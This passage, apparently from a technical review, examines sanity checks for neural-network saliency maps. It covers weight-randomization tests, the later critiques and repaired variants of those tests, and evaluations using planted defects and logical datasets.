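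The comparison with class activation mapping matters more for saliency maps. That method weights the feature maps by their importance to a class, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% with trained weights to 33.8% with random ones. Adding up activations finds the object without any training, but a map that uses the class weights depends on what the network learned. The single-object argument is therefore a reason to accept some similarity between the maps of trained and random networks, but probably not nearly identical maps when they are supposed to explain a class.

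### The task as a hidden variable

Yona and Greenfeld express their objection as a causal diagram with four variables: the task T, the image X, the choice M between a trained and a random network, and the map S. The task affects which images appear and also what the trained network learns. The image and the network both affect the map. In the language of causal inference, the task confounds the effect of the network on the map, and the remedy is to average over tasks:

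Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here Mₜ is the network trained on task t, M′ is the random network, and the last factor is the probability of the task given the image. The original test is the special case where all the tasks are ordinary ones, such as naming the digit.

"Confounding" is arguably the wrong word, because Adebayo and colleagues kept the image fixed and replaced the network themselves, so nothing else could have caused the change in the map. The task determines how large the effect of training is. The practical conclusion is still that a result for one kind of task may not hold for another. Differences with opposite signs can also cancel when the formula adds them up, which Yona and Greenfeld avoid in practice by looking at each task separately.

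### Changing the task

They built tasks in which a trained network should respond to different parts of the image than a random one, then compared the gradient with guided backpropagation. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still described the failure of guided backpropagation as one of the most discussed findings of the original tests.

In the first task, half of the images show only half of a digit, and the network has to classify each image as complete or incomplete. It can do this perfectly by checking one half of the image. For complete digits, this network's guided backpropagation map was clearly different from a random network's. These were ordinary MNIST digits, so the difference came from the task and not from an unusual image.

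The second task adds a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. Yona and Greenfeld trained one network to identify the added shape, if any, and another to identify the digit, both with a test accuracy of 0.99. For the same image, the guided backpropagation map highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. This comparison is more informative than one with a random network, because both networks are accurate and only one of the two objects is relevant to each network's task.

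Each image in the third task combines two small ImageNet photographs. One photograph comes from a group of five classes that includes espresso and banana, and the other from a group that includes baboon and payphone. The correct label is always the class from the first group. Yona and Greenfeld further trained an 18-layer ResNet that already recognized ImageNet classes, reaching an accuracy of about 0.77 on this task. For an espresso next to a baboon, the maps highlighted only the espresso. The maps from before the extra training highlighted both photographs, as did those of a random network.

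So guided backpropagation does respond to the model in these tasks, and it highlights the right object. But the evidence is a few printed examples without similarity scores. It is also compatible with the earlier finding that the method depends mainly on the lower layers, because networks trained on different tasks can differ there. A network that only has to recognize digits may stop responding to rectangles in its lower layers. Yona and Greenfeld did not check whether one network's maps differ between two classes, such as "espresso" and "banana", which is where Nie and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues had found the problem.

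### Images and text

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) asked whether the results for images also hold for language. They ran the cascade on an Inception image classifier and on BERT, a language model they had further trained to tell positive sentences from negative ones. For both models, they computed integrated gradients in the usual way and without multiplying the average slope by the input's difference from the baseline.

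With that factor, the outline of the object stayed visible in the image maps throughout the cascade. Without it, the maps looked random from the third stage on, and their SSIM with the original map was about half as high. Adebayo and colleagues had suspected this effect but hadn't isolated it in the cascade. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues removed the corresponding factor from DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP, these methods also responded clearly to the random weights.

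For text, both versions of integrated gradients changed as soon as the cascade began. BERT represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers, and integrated gradients gives each number a score. The researchers add these scores up to get one per word, so positive and negative scores partly cancel. The numbers also don't form a visible shape, as the pixels in a picture of a bird do, so multiplying by them leaves little trace in the result.

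They conclude that maps are more sensitive to random weights for text than for images. Part of this difference may come from the measures, since they used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. They also calculated rank correlation, and its median was close to zero for both, so by that measure the image maps were no less sensitive than the text maps. The experiment was also small, with ten random draws per stage and at most ten examples. The finding about the multiplying factor seems more secure than the one about text.

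The results of Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest that a map might also change during the cascade because the approximation of integrated gradients becomes less accurate. They think this happened because random weights made the slopes fluctuate more. They measured how badly the maps predicted changes in the output, and this error rose from about 2.8 for the trained image network to about 12.7 million partway through the cascade. The random network may also have produced much larger outputs, which alone would increase the error. Still, anyone who runs the test with integrated gradients should check that the scores add up to the right total at every stage, because otherwise a numerical failure can look like sensitivity to the model.

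### Disagreement with occlusion tests

Researchers had meanwhile begun to treat passing the tests as a goal in itself. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient times input and LRP by comparing the gradients of all the logits and setting the scores of seemingly irrelevant pixels to zero. The modified methods pass the tests, but the paper says only that their maps may be better. It also calls for tests that disrupt the network less.

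Binder and colleagues checked whether the methods that do best under randomization also do best in a perturbation test. They used the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images and three networks, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. For each map, they took the 30 patches with the highest average relevance, replaced them one by one with the same patches from a blurred copy of the image, and measured how much the probability of the class fell. The patches were 15 pixels wide in one run and 8 in another. Blurring removes texture but keeps the colors, so the altered images are less unusual than images with random squares.

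Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better in this test than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. In the cascade, guided backpropagation did worse than all three.

Binder and colleagues regard this as a reason to doubt the randomization test as a way of ranking methods. But the occlusion test may be wrong instead. It averages relevance over patches, which probably suits smooth maps better than grainy ones. It may also reward maps that ignore the class. Covering the only object in a photograph lowers the probability of the correct class, so a method that always highlights the main object will do well even if it would highlight the same object for "transverse flute". The single-object problem that Yona and Greenfeld found in the randomization test therefore affects this test too, in the opposite direction. (Several of the researchers had also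 helped develop LRP, which benefits from the comparison.)

They acknowledge that occlusion produces partly implausible images and that the result depends on how the images are altered. They argue that it at least tests the trained network that people will use, whereas the cascade tests networks that nobody would use. This is a fair point when ranking methods for a single finished network, but it applies less to debugging, where an engineer compares the maps of a faulty network with those of a repaired one and needs them to differ.

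### Noise lowers the similarity score

Binder and colleagues offer two explanations for the disagreement. The first is that noisy maps get good scores in the randomization test whether or not the noise has anything to do with the model. Consider the second factor of SSIM, which contains the covariance σ_AB of the two patches:

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

If the covariance can't be negative and everything else is fixed, the second factor of SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero. It then equals C₂/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂), which is close to zero unless the patches are nearly flat. The first factor is never larger than 1, so the lowest possible score is at most this value. Two maps of unrelated noise reach it, and in this test low similarity counts as a good result.

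Suppose a method returns the same picture for every network and adds fresh noise each time. If the noise has three times the standard deviation of the picture, its variance is nine times as large. When the means are zero and the constants negligible, the SSIM of two such maps is

1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1

Without the noise it would be 1. The method never uses the network, but the noise alone makes it look sensitive to the weights.

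Other measures have the same problem. Under similar assumptions, the rank correlation is lowest when the two rankings are unrelated. For the average squared difference, Binder and colleagues first rescale each map so that its average squared score is 1. The difference between two unrelated maps with a mean of zero is then 1 + 1 = 2, the largest value possible without a negative covariance. In their experiments, the difference came close to 2 for the gradient and integrated gradients as the weights became random.

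They see this as a sign that noise explains the good results of gradient methods. It may be, but a method that depends on the weights could get the same value. Unlike a random number generator, the gradient returns the same map every time for the same network and image, so running each method twice on the trained network would tell the two apart. The noise consists of slopes that fluctuate sharply between neighboring pixels and nearby images, and those slopes do depend on the weights. The theorem does rule out comparing a grainy method with a smooth one by how much their maps change, because a lower SSIM for the grainy method may mean that it depends more on the network, or only that its maps are grainier.

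### What should survive random top layers

The second explanation concerns the cascade, which randomizes the network from the top down. After any stage except the last, the model has the form g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, and g is the randomized layers above them. Binder and colleagues give three reasons why even a faithful map should stay partly the same.

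If the lower layers do not use a feature, randomizing the layers above them cannot make it relevant. For example, if an image has three pixels and φ computes only ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), the output cannot depend on x₃ for any g. A faithful map must therefore give the third pixel a score of zero both before and after randomization, which raises the similarity between the two maps.

To see whether this happens in a real network, Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16, randomized the rest five times and computed LRP maps for three photographs. Lake water, grass and skin had little relevance before and after randomization, while the outline of a fish, a golf ball and parts of a face and a hat kept their relevance. Maps of the activations at layer 12 already showed much of this pattern. But because it is disputed whether LRP responds enough to the upper layers, these maps can't show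 how much a faithful map should change. The logical argument doesn't depend on LRP, but it applies strictly only to features that the lower layers ignore completely.

Some networks also have skip connections, which add a layer's input directly to its output. Suppose a layer with a trained weight of 0.2 receives a signal h and passes on h + 0.2h = 1.2h. If randomization changes the weight to −0.1, it passes on 0.9h. The signal is weaker, but each pixel's share of it is the same. In ResNet-34, randomizing a single layer left the 1,000 logits clearly correlated with their earlier values. Binder and colleagues also compared LRP maps before and after randomizing one of the last layers, and the maps barely changed. This is a good reason not to expect a new map when only one layer is random, but it doesn't justify similar maps in the cascade, which starts by randomizing the layer that produces the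 logits.

### Large activations

The third reason applies to any ReLU network. A unit with a large activation usually has a large influence on the next layer, even if the connecting weights are random. Suppose a neuron receives two groups of inputs, and every input in the first group is at least K times as large as any input in the second. Suppose also that its weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. Each group's total contribution is then normal with mean zero, and its standard deviation is proportional to the square root of the sum of the group's squared inputs.

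The ratio of two such totals follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. If the group with large inputs makes a positive contribution, the probability that the other group's contribution is at least as large is at most

1/2 − (1/π) · arctan(K · √(n_L/n_S))

where n_L and n_S are the numbers of large and small inputs. With groups of equal size and a tenfold gap, this is 0.5 − 0.468, or about 3%.

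| Gap between large and small inputs (K) | Small inputs for each large one | Highest probability that the small inputs contribute more |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 15% |
| 10 | 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 9 | 9% |
| 10 | 100 | 25% |

The small inputs can therefore make up for their size only if there are many more of them. Binder and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the activations of their three trained networks and found them generally low. In most layers of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, at least 30% of the activations are zero, and a unit at zero contributes nothing whatever its weight.

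For methods such as gradient times input, a larger positive contribution to a neuron generally gives a score with a larger absolute value. The parts of an image that strongly activate the last trained layer should therefore keep large scores after randomization. This helps explain why objects stay visible in many maps.

The argument doesn't explain why signs would stay the same, since a random weight is as likely to be negative as positive. It predicts that absolute scores will partly survive randomization and that signed scores will not, as happened with integrated gradients in 2018. Binder and colleagues agree that the test is most misleading when researchers discard the signs. The argument also doesn't account for maps that stay almost identical after the cascade, which are better explained by the convergence that Sixt and colleagues found in the backward pass. The theory is less helpful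 between these extremes, because nobody has worked out how similar a faithful method's maps should be. An SSIM of 0.3 after randomizing the top half of a network could be too high for one architecture and too low for another.

Binder and colleagues suggest excluding from the comparison the pixels that the lower layers already ignore and the part of the map that comes through skip connections. They admit that these corrections depend on the architecture, whereas the original test worked for any network. In the 2022 version, they argue against using the test to rank methods. In the 2023 conference version, they soften the general conclusion and warn against relying on any single test. In both versions, they recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomization has any effect on the map.

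### Randomizing from the bottom up

Two of these researchers then worked on repairing the test. *Sanity Checks Revisited*, a 2023 workshop paper by Hedström, Weber and colleagues, introduced a smooth version and an efficient version, which Hedström and colleagues described in detail in 2024. They also changed two parts of the procedure that Binder and colleagues had criticized.

One is the rescaling of the maps, which divides each score by the square root of the average squared score instead of by the largest score. For the map (2, −1), the average square is 2.5, so the rescaled map is about (1.26, −0.63).

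The order in which the layers are randomized also matters. If randomization starts at the bottom, no trained features reach the upper layers. On ImageNet, accuracy fell to chance after the first randomized layer in either order, but the maps changed faster when randomization started at the bottom. Guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP, which had barely responded to random top layers, responded more. The differences between methods became smaller, but their ranking stayed much the same.

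Randomizing the bottom layers first avoids the problem of surviving features, but it misses methods that ignore the top layers. Such methods pass as soon as the lower layers are random, whereas the original order, which starts at the top, would detect them.

### The smooth version

The smooth test reduces the noise in the maps before comparing them. It computes maps for N slightly altered copies of the image, averages them, and does the same for the randomized network f̂:

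q = ρ( (1/N) Σ Φ(x + ηᵢ, f, y), (1/N) Σ Φ(x + ηᵢ, f̂, y) )

Here Φ is the explanation function, y is the class, ηᵢ is the random noise added to the i-th copy, and ρ is a similarity measure such as SSIM. Hedström and colleagues tried between 1 and 300 copies and recommend 50, because the results changed little above 50.

For the method that adds noise to a fixed picture, averaging 50 independent copies would reduce the variance of the noise from 9 times that of the picture to 0.18 times. The SSIM would rise from 0.1 to 1/1.18, or about 0.85, which correctly suggests that the method hardly depends on the network.

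In the experiments, SSIM rose strongly for gradient methods and barely changed for guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP. This supports the claim that noise had helped the gradient methods. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Either averaging over 50 copies removes only part of the noise, or the methods differ in how much they depend on the weights.

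The smooth test also requires 50 times as many maps, and it doesn't test quite the method that people use. For the gradient, it is roughly the original test applied to SmoothGrad, as Hedström and colleagues acknowledge. They add that if a method's maps are noisy in practice, removing the noise before the test may make the method look different from what users will see.

### The efficient version

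The efficient test doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how complex each map is and calculates the relative increase after randomizing the whole network:

q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

where e is the original map, ê is the map of the random network and ξ is the entropy of a map's scores. To calculate the entropy, the test sorts the scores into bins (100 in the experiments) and finds the share pᵢ of the pixels that falls into each one:

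ξ(e) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

If half of the original scores fall into one bin and half into another, the entropy is 1, using logarithms to base 2. If the random network's scores are spread evenly over four bins, the entropy is 2 and q is 1. A positive q means that the map became more complex. Hedström and colleagues expect this of a faithful method because a random network's output is less certain. The test needs only two maps per image, so it takes much less computation than the original test.

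But it measures something different, because entropy depends on how many pixels have each score and not on where they are. If a method highlighted the husky for the trained network and an equally large patch of sky for the random one, q could be zero even though the map had changed completely. q could also be high when every pixel kept its rank, if the scores became more evenly spread.

The expectation that a faithful map should become more complex after randomization is an assumption, too. It fits when the trained network uses a small object and the random network responds to everything. It doesn't fit a linear model, where the gradient map is the list of weights, because trained weights can be as evenly spread as random ones. Hedström and colleagues found that no method reached the entropy of a completely random map and concluded that all of them do poorly in absolute terms. But a random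 convolutional network still has local filters and responds to edges, so its correct map may not look like pure noise.

### Changed rankings and random maps

Hedström and colleagues ranked ten methods with both the original and the efficient test. They used VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet, and the small network LeNet on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The two tests often produced very different rankings. Guided backpropagation moved above the gradient and SmoothGrad in the efficient test, the reverse of the original recommendation. No method was best in all four settings.

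As a control, they included random maps, which can do well in the original test. Their entropy stays about the same, so the efficient test should give them a q near zero. The random maps consistently scored lower in the efficient test, which is an improvement.

Even so, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and the epsilon version of LRP ranked slightly below the random maps in some settings. This is probably because a method gets a negative q if its maps become simpler when the network is randomized. It can then rank below the random maps even though, unlike them, it responds to the weights.

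### Are the repaired tests more reliable?

To compare the tests themselves, Hedström and colleagues altered the images or the weights and ran each test again. After a minor alteration, a reliable test should give similar scores and rank the methods in the same order. After a disruptive one, its scores should change and the methods should rank lower. The reliability score combines these four criteria into a number between 0 and 1. These are the averages over four groups of saliency methods:

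| Network and images | Original test | Smooth test | Efficient test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, Fashion-MNIST | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Across the 16 combinations of network and method group, the efficient test was most reliable in nine, the smooth test in seven and the original in none. But the improvements were mostly small, and they nearly disappeared on ImageNet. Many were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. No test had a reliability score close to 1. The score measures only whether a test behaves consistently, which doesn't establish that the test measures agreement with the model.

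Both versions add new settings. The smooth test requires a noise level and a number of copies, and the efficient test requires a number of bins. Hedström and colleagues chose 100 bins by experiment after standard statistical rules gave inconsistent results. The efficient test may also depend on the size of the object in the image.

### A yes-or-no test

The maps from all ten methods changed to some degree when the weights were random, so Hedström and colleagues conclude that every method passes if the test is only used to check whether the map depends on the model. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test this way, but then it can't help anyone choose between these ten methods. Yona and Greenfeld had already warned that the requirement might be too weak for that.

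None of them rejects the requirement that a map depend on the model. Yona and Greenfeld say that nobody should use a map that is independent of the model to explain or debug it. Binder and colleagues agree that changing the parameters should change the map, and Hedström and colleagues call the idea "both important and insightful".

A method can pass a randomization test by responding to the lower layers alone, so reporting which layers a map responds to, and by which measure, would be more useful than reporting only that the method passed.

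The test result still depends heavily on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomizes the last three layers of VGG-16 and uses the result only as a complementary diagnostic because of the objections by Binder and colleagues. For one of its own methods, SplitLRP, the rank correlation with the original map was about 1.00 and the histogram measure about 0.99, but the SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56. The first two values suggest that the map does not depend on those layers, while the SSIM suggests that randomizing them changes it substantially.

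*Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM and cites Binder and colleagues as the reason. It keeps the rank correlation of absolute scores, although Binder and colleagues also showed that noise lowers rank correlation and that discarding the signs makes the test more misleading. Replacing SSIM with another similarity measure doesn't solve the problem they identified, because large activations and ignored features remain in the maps whatever the measure.

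## 2020 to 2026: the checks in use and tests with known answers

If a saliency method passes the randomization tests, its maps depend on the network in some way, but they can still be wrong. Researchers can test the maps by giving a network a known defect and checking whether the maps show it.

### Planted defects

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted several kinds of defect. They trained some networks on images with misleading backgrounds and others on wrong labels, replaced trained weights with random ones, and gave networks images unlike any in their training data.

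In "Debugging Tests for Model Explanations" (2020), Adebayo and colleagues pasted birds onto pictures of the sky and dogs onto pictures of a bamboo forest, so that a network trained on these images could tell the classes apart by the background alone. The saliency methods they tested revealed this defect.

The maps were much less useful for finding wrong labels. For a mislabeled training image, a network that had learned the wrong label produced a map similar to that of a network that had learned the right one. If the image shows a bird, both networks probably respond to the bird and differ only in the label they give it, so a map of where the evidence lies can't show that the label is wrong.

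The experiments with random weights confirmed that methods with a modified backward pass, such as guided backpropagation, barely respond to the higher layers.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues also showed maps and predictions to 54 people and asked them to judge whether a network was fit for use. The participants mostly failed to identify defective networks from the maps and relied on the predictions instead. This suggests that even a map containing evidence of a defect may not change a user's mind. The 2018 dispute over integrated gradients was partly about what a viewer would notice, but neither side had tested viewers.

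### Defects the user does not expect

Anyone who suspects the background can check whether the map highlights it. But people debugging a network often don't know what to suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used medical X-rays and photographs of dogs, and made one class recognizable by an added signal, which was a small text tag, a stripe or a blurred background. After confirming that the resulting networks relied on the signal, they compared their maps with those of normal networks in three ways:

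- Known signal: on images with the signal, does the defective network's map highlight it?
- Cause for concern: on ordinary images, does the defective network's map differ from the normal network's?
- False alarm: on images with the signal, does the normal network's map look like the defective network's?

The methods were ineffective when the user didn't know about the signal, especially when the signal was the blur. They also made normal networks look as if they relied on signals they didn't use.

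A two-pixel example shows why ordinary images may not reveal the problem. Suppose x2 is the brightness of the tag, the normal network computes 2x1, and the defective one computes 2x1 + 5x2. On an image without the tag, (1, 0), gradient times input gives (2, 0) for both networks. The maps differ only on a tagged image such as (1, 1), where they are (2, 0) and (2, 5). The plain gradient differs even without the tag, but in a real photograph the user would have to recognize the tag's shape among more than 150,000 slopes.

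Blur is harder still because it affects the whole background. Even a correct map could only highlight the background, and the user would have to guess which of its properties mattered. The false alarms probably arise because a method that partly redraws the input will highlight a text tag's sharp edges whatever the network does.

### Logical datasets

A network trained on photographs might use many things besides a planted signal. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) removed this uncertainty by using lists of numbers as inputs. Some of the numbers feed into AND, OR and XOR gates, and a final gate combines the results into a true or false label. (Here, XOR is true when exactly one of its inputs is true.) The remaining numbers have no effect on the label.

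The label of a two-input AND gate is true only if both inputs are true, so a network needs both to get a true case right. One false input is enough to establish a false label. The researchers could therefore determine which inputs were needed in every case. They generated all possible input combinations for 21 such datasets and trained small convolutional networks and two-layer Transformers on them. For the main results, they kept only the networks that got every test case right, about three quarters of the total.

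They then counted how often a method scored a needed input below the highest-scoring irrelevant one. None of the 14 methods avoided this consistently. These are the averages for some of them, giving equal weight to true and false labels:

| Method | Cases where a needed input scores too low | Excess accuracy after retraining (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 26% | 22 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 28% | 41 |
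| DeconvNet | 32% | 34 |
| DeepLIFT | 32% | 36 |
| KernelSHAP (an approximation of SHAP) | 45% | 39 |
| Grad-CAM | 46% | 52 |

If anything, the percentages make the methods look better than they are, because Schwenke and Atzmueller tried keeping negative scores, setting them to zero and taking absolute values, then used whichever gave the fewest failures for each method. For integrated gradients, absolute values worked best. All the methods did poorly on XOR gates, where the effect of one input depends on the others, which a single score per input can't express.

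The last column of the table comes from a version of remove-and-retrain. The researchers masked every input that scored no higher than the highest-scoring irrelevant input, trained new networks on the remaining inputs, and compared their accuracy with what those inputs could logically establish. The new networks were much more accurate than the remaining inputs should have allowed.

They could do this because the pattern of missing inputs contained information about the label. Suppose a method gives both inputs of an AND gate high scores when the label is true and low scores when it is false. After masking, true cases keep both inputs and false cases lose both, so a new network can get every case right just by checking whether the inputs are missing. This is another reason to distrust accuracy after retraining, which also favors blurry maps.

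Some of the failures may be accurate descriptions of the network, though. A network can get every label right and still have a logit that varies slightly with an irrelevant input, as Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge. For inputs of 0 or 1, take

ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.01x3

and let the label be true if this exceeds 0.5. The label is then exactly "x1 AND x2". At (0, 0, 1) the ReLU is off, so the gradient is (0, 0, 0.01) and the irrelevant input gets the highest score. The gradient is correct about the logit. It just doesn't show which inputs establish the label.

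Integrated gradients had the fewest failures here, although it did worse than a random ranking in the original remove-and-retrain benchmark. The logical datasets have no edges or neighboring pixels, so results on them are weak evidence about photographs. Schwenke and Atzmueller argue that images mostly involve AND and OR relations and rarely XOR, which would help explain why the maps often seem to work, but they didn't test this on images.

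### Randomizing only the last layers

Planted defects require training new networks, so people who develop or apply a saliency method more often run a version of the parameter randomization test. *Hidden Monotonicity* uses it on methods that first split a ReLU network into two parts. The split relies on the identity

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b

For example, ReLU(2x1 − x2) equals max(2x1, x2) − x2, and neither max(2x1, x2) nor x2 falls when a pixel gets brighter. Splitting every layer this way turns the network into the difference between two networks with only non-negative weights. SplitLRP applies LRP to the split network, while SplitCAM combines one layer's activations with modified slopes from that network.

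The test randomizes the last three layers of VGG-16, which turn the features into class scores. The table gives the average similarity of the maps before and after randomization for 566 ImageNet photographs, so lower numbers mean the maps changed more.

| Method | Histograms of gradients | Signed rank correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
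| DeepLIFT | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| DeconvNet | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| SplitCAM | 0.72 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.73 | 0.15 to 0.32 |
| SplitLRP | 0.99 to 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

Measured by SSIM alone, DeepLIFT depends less on the last layers than DeconvNet does, which contradicts the other two measures and the results of Sixt and colleagues. *Hidden Monotonicity* also concludes that SplitCAM depends more on the weights than every older method in the comparison, but only the SSIM results support this. On the histogram measure, SplitCAM's maps changed less than those of any older method except DeconvNet.

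The paper attributes the stability of SplitLRP's rankings to non-negative weights, which make signals grow from layer to layer until they outweigh any change at the top. Sixt and colleagues proved that products of non-negative matrices converge to rank one, which may be a better explanation because it predicts that the pattern stays the same, not just that it changes little.

The same maps did well when *Hidden Monotonicity* removed the highest-ranked pixels and measured the fall in the class's logit. One version of SplitLRP scored 2.29 on this test, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients and 1.59 for a random ranking. So the method finds influential pixels but can't explain why the network chose one class over another. That may be enough for locating the object, but it isn't enough for debugging a misclassification.

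### Ten random layers

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, randomized ten layers chosen at random. They ran the test on ResNets and DenseNets, which are convolutional, and on Vision Transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. For each method, they calculated

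degradation = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the original map and the new one. Each test used 32 photographs of pets and three training runs.

| Network | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Vision Transformer (base) | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50, trained from scratch | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
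| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

All the maps changed substantially, so these methods depend on the weights in Transformers as well as in convolutional networks. The comparison between methods is less informative, because Grad-CAM always changed least but also produces the smoothest maps, and noise alone can make the other methods look more sensitive. The absolute value in the formula is also a drawback, because a map with all its signs reversed would have a degradation of 0.

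The pretrained ResNet-50 had a degradation close to 1, which Cedro and Chlebus interpret as a stronger dependence on what the network learned. But pretraining didn't consistently make the maps agree better with the regions people had marked. Pretrained networks scored higher than networks trained from scratch in 15 of 60 comparisons and no higher in another 15. The other 30 showed no significant difference.

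Agreement with the marked regions was poor overall. One measure selects the highest-ranked pixels, as many as the marked region contains, and calculates the share that lies inside the region. A random ranking would score about the fraction of the image that the region covers. For collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, the regions cover 1.4% of the image on average, and the maps scored between about 1% and 3%. Most of the networks still classified these X-rays fairly well. The networks may have relied on something outside the marked regions, or the maps may have failed to show what the networks used. The randomization test can't distinguish between these explanations.

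### Shuffling the pixels

Cedro and Chlebus also tested whether the maps depend on the input. They shuffled the pixels of each photograph, computed the map again and measured its distance from the original map:

distance = √(Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R′ᵢ)²)

where R and R′ are the relevances before and after shuffling. Most of the gradient-based maps changed very little by this measure. For ResNet-18, the distance was 0.007 for the gradient, 0.003 for integrated gradients and 0.082 for Grad-CAM. For the two Vision Transformers, Grad-CAM's distance was 0.000.

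These numbers are hard to interpret because the distance depends on the size of the scores. The maps (2, −1) and (−1, 2) are about 4.2 apart, while (0.02, −0.01) and (−0.01, 0.02) are about 0.04 apart, even though the two scores swap places in both pairs. Unless the maps are on the same scale, a small distance can mean only that the scores are small.

It is also unclear how much a correct map should change. For the linear model 2x1 − x2, swapping the pixels turns the input (3, 1) into (1, 3):

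| Method | Map before | Map after | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, −1) | (2, −1) | 0 |
| Gradient times input | (6, −1) | (2, −3) | 4.5 |
| Copy of the image | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | 2.8 |

The gradient gets the worst possible score even though it gives the slopes exactly, and a method that ignores the model and returns the image passes. In a deep network, shuffling usually moves the image to another linear region, so a gradient map that didn't change would be suspicious.

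### A weather model with controls

Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) present a more informative version of the test in *GNN-VIEW*, a tool for inspecting models that forecast the weather or the ocean. Their weather model takes two states of the atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later. The input contains about 4.8 million numbers in 166 fields, each of which is one variable, such as temperature at a certain pressure level, at one of the two times. They use integrated gradients to explain one predicted value at one place, with average conditions as the baseline.

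They randomized all the weights at once, repeated this with five random seeds, and compared the maps in four ways:

- Trained with random: does training change the map?
- Random with random: how similar are the maps of two untrained models?
- Trained with input: does the map redraw the input?
- Random with input: how much does an untrained model's map redraw it?

For two predictions about Hurricane Laura in 2020, the random models' maps resembled each other more than they resembled the trained model's maps. The results were similar for 50 randomly chosen predictions and for 50 of the trained model's worst predictions.

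Comparing random models with each other provides a reference level that most versions of the test lack. If a method returns the same map for every model, the similarity between two random models and the similarity between the trained model and a random one are both 1. If it returns new noise each time, both are about 0. The trained model does not stand out in either case, so the comparison detects both methods that redraw the input and methods that only produce noise.

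The weight randomization test can also miss a real dependence on the weights. The gradient map of a large linear model is the list of its weights, and a trained list may be as similar to a random list as two random lists are to each other. Finding a difference between these two similarities is therefore good evidence that the map depends on training, but finding none doesn't show that the map ignores training. Randomizing all the layers at once also can't reveal that a method responds only to the lower layers.

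The spatial pattern of the maps had almost no correlation with the input fields. Lucatelli and colleagues used ordinary correlation for this comparison because most of the scores are close to zero, which would inflate a rank correlation, much as the black pixels did for MNIST. But when they added up the absolute scores within each field and ranked the fields by their totals, the ranking resembled one based on the size of the input values.

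They also removed each of the 166 fields in turn by setting it to its average value. The resulting change in the prediction followed the field's relevance more closely than it followed the size of the input. This supports the maps, but the test isn't independent of the method, because integrated gradients uses essentially the same average values as its baseline.

The tool's main example is a poor rainfall forecast for the hurricane. The highest-ranked fields were temperature and geopotential (a measure of the height of a pressure level) at high altitudes. Moisture and wind hardly featured, and earlier rainfall wasn't in the top ten. Lucatelli and colleagues suggest that the model may rely on large-scale circulation instead of the processes that produce rain. They offer this as a hypothesis to test, which seems the right use for a map that has passed these checks.

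### Do the 2018 verdicts hold?

The three recent applications randomize different parts of the network and measure similarity differently:

| Source | Random weights | Similarity of maps | Reference level |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hidden Monotonicity* | Last three layers | Signed rank correlation, histograms, SSIM | None |
| Cedro and Chlebus | Ten random layers | Absolute value of correlation | None |
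| Lucatelli and colleagues | All layers, five times | Signed correlation | Pairs of random models |

The favorable verdicts on the gradient and Grad-CAM hold up in one important sense, because their maps change with the weights in both convolutional networks and Vision Transformers. Lucatelli and colleagues report that integrated gradients does fairly well on their model, although earlier work had rated it poorly. The two findings differ less than they seem to, because the signed rank correlation had already fallen to zero in 2018, and in Lucatelli and colleagues' own results the input reappears once the signs are discarded. The choice of measure probably explains more of the difference than the change from photographs to weather data.

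None of the three applications reruns the test on guided backpropagation, whose failure was the best-known result. The closest evidence is that DeconvNet is insensitive to the last three layers of VGG-16.

The original paper still influences how researchers describe the field. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 taxonomy of attribution methods relies on it for the idea that the tests are necessary conditions, which has withstood the objections raised since 2018, and for the conclusion about guided backpropagation, which holds only for the higher layers.

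### The randomized network as a null hypothesis

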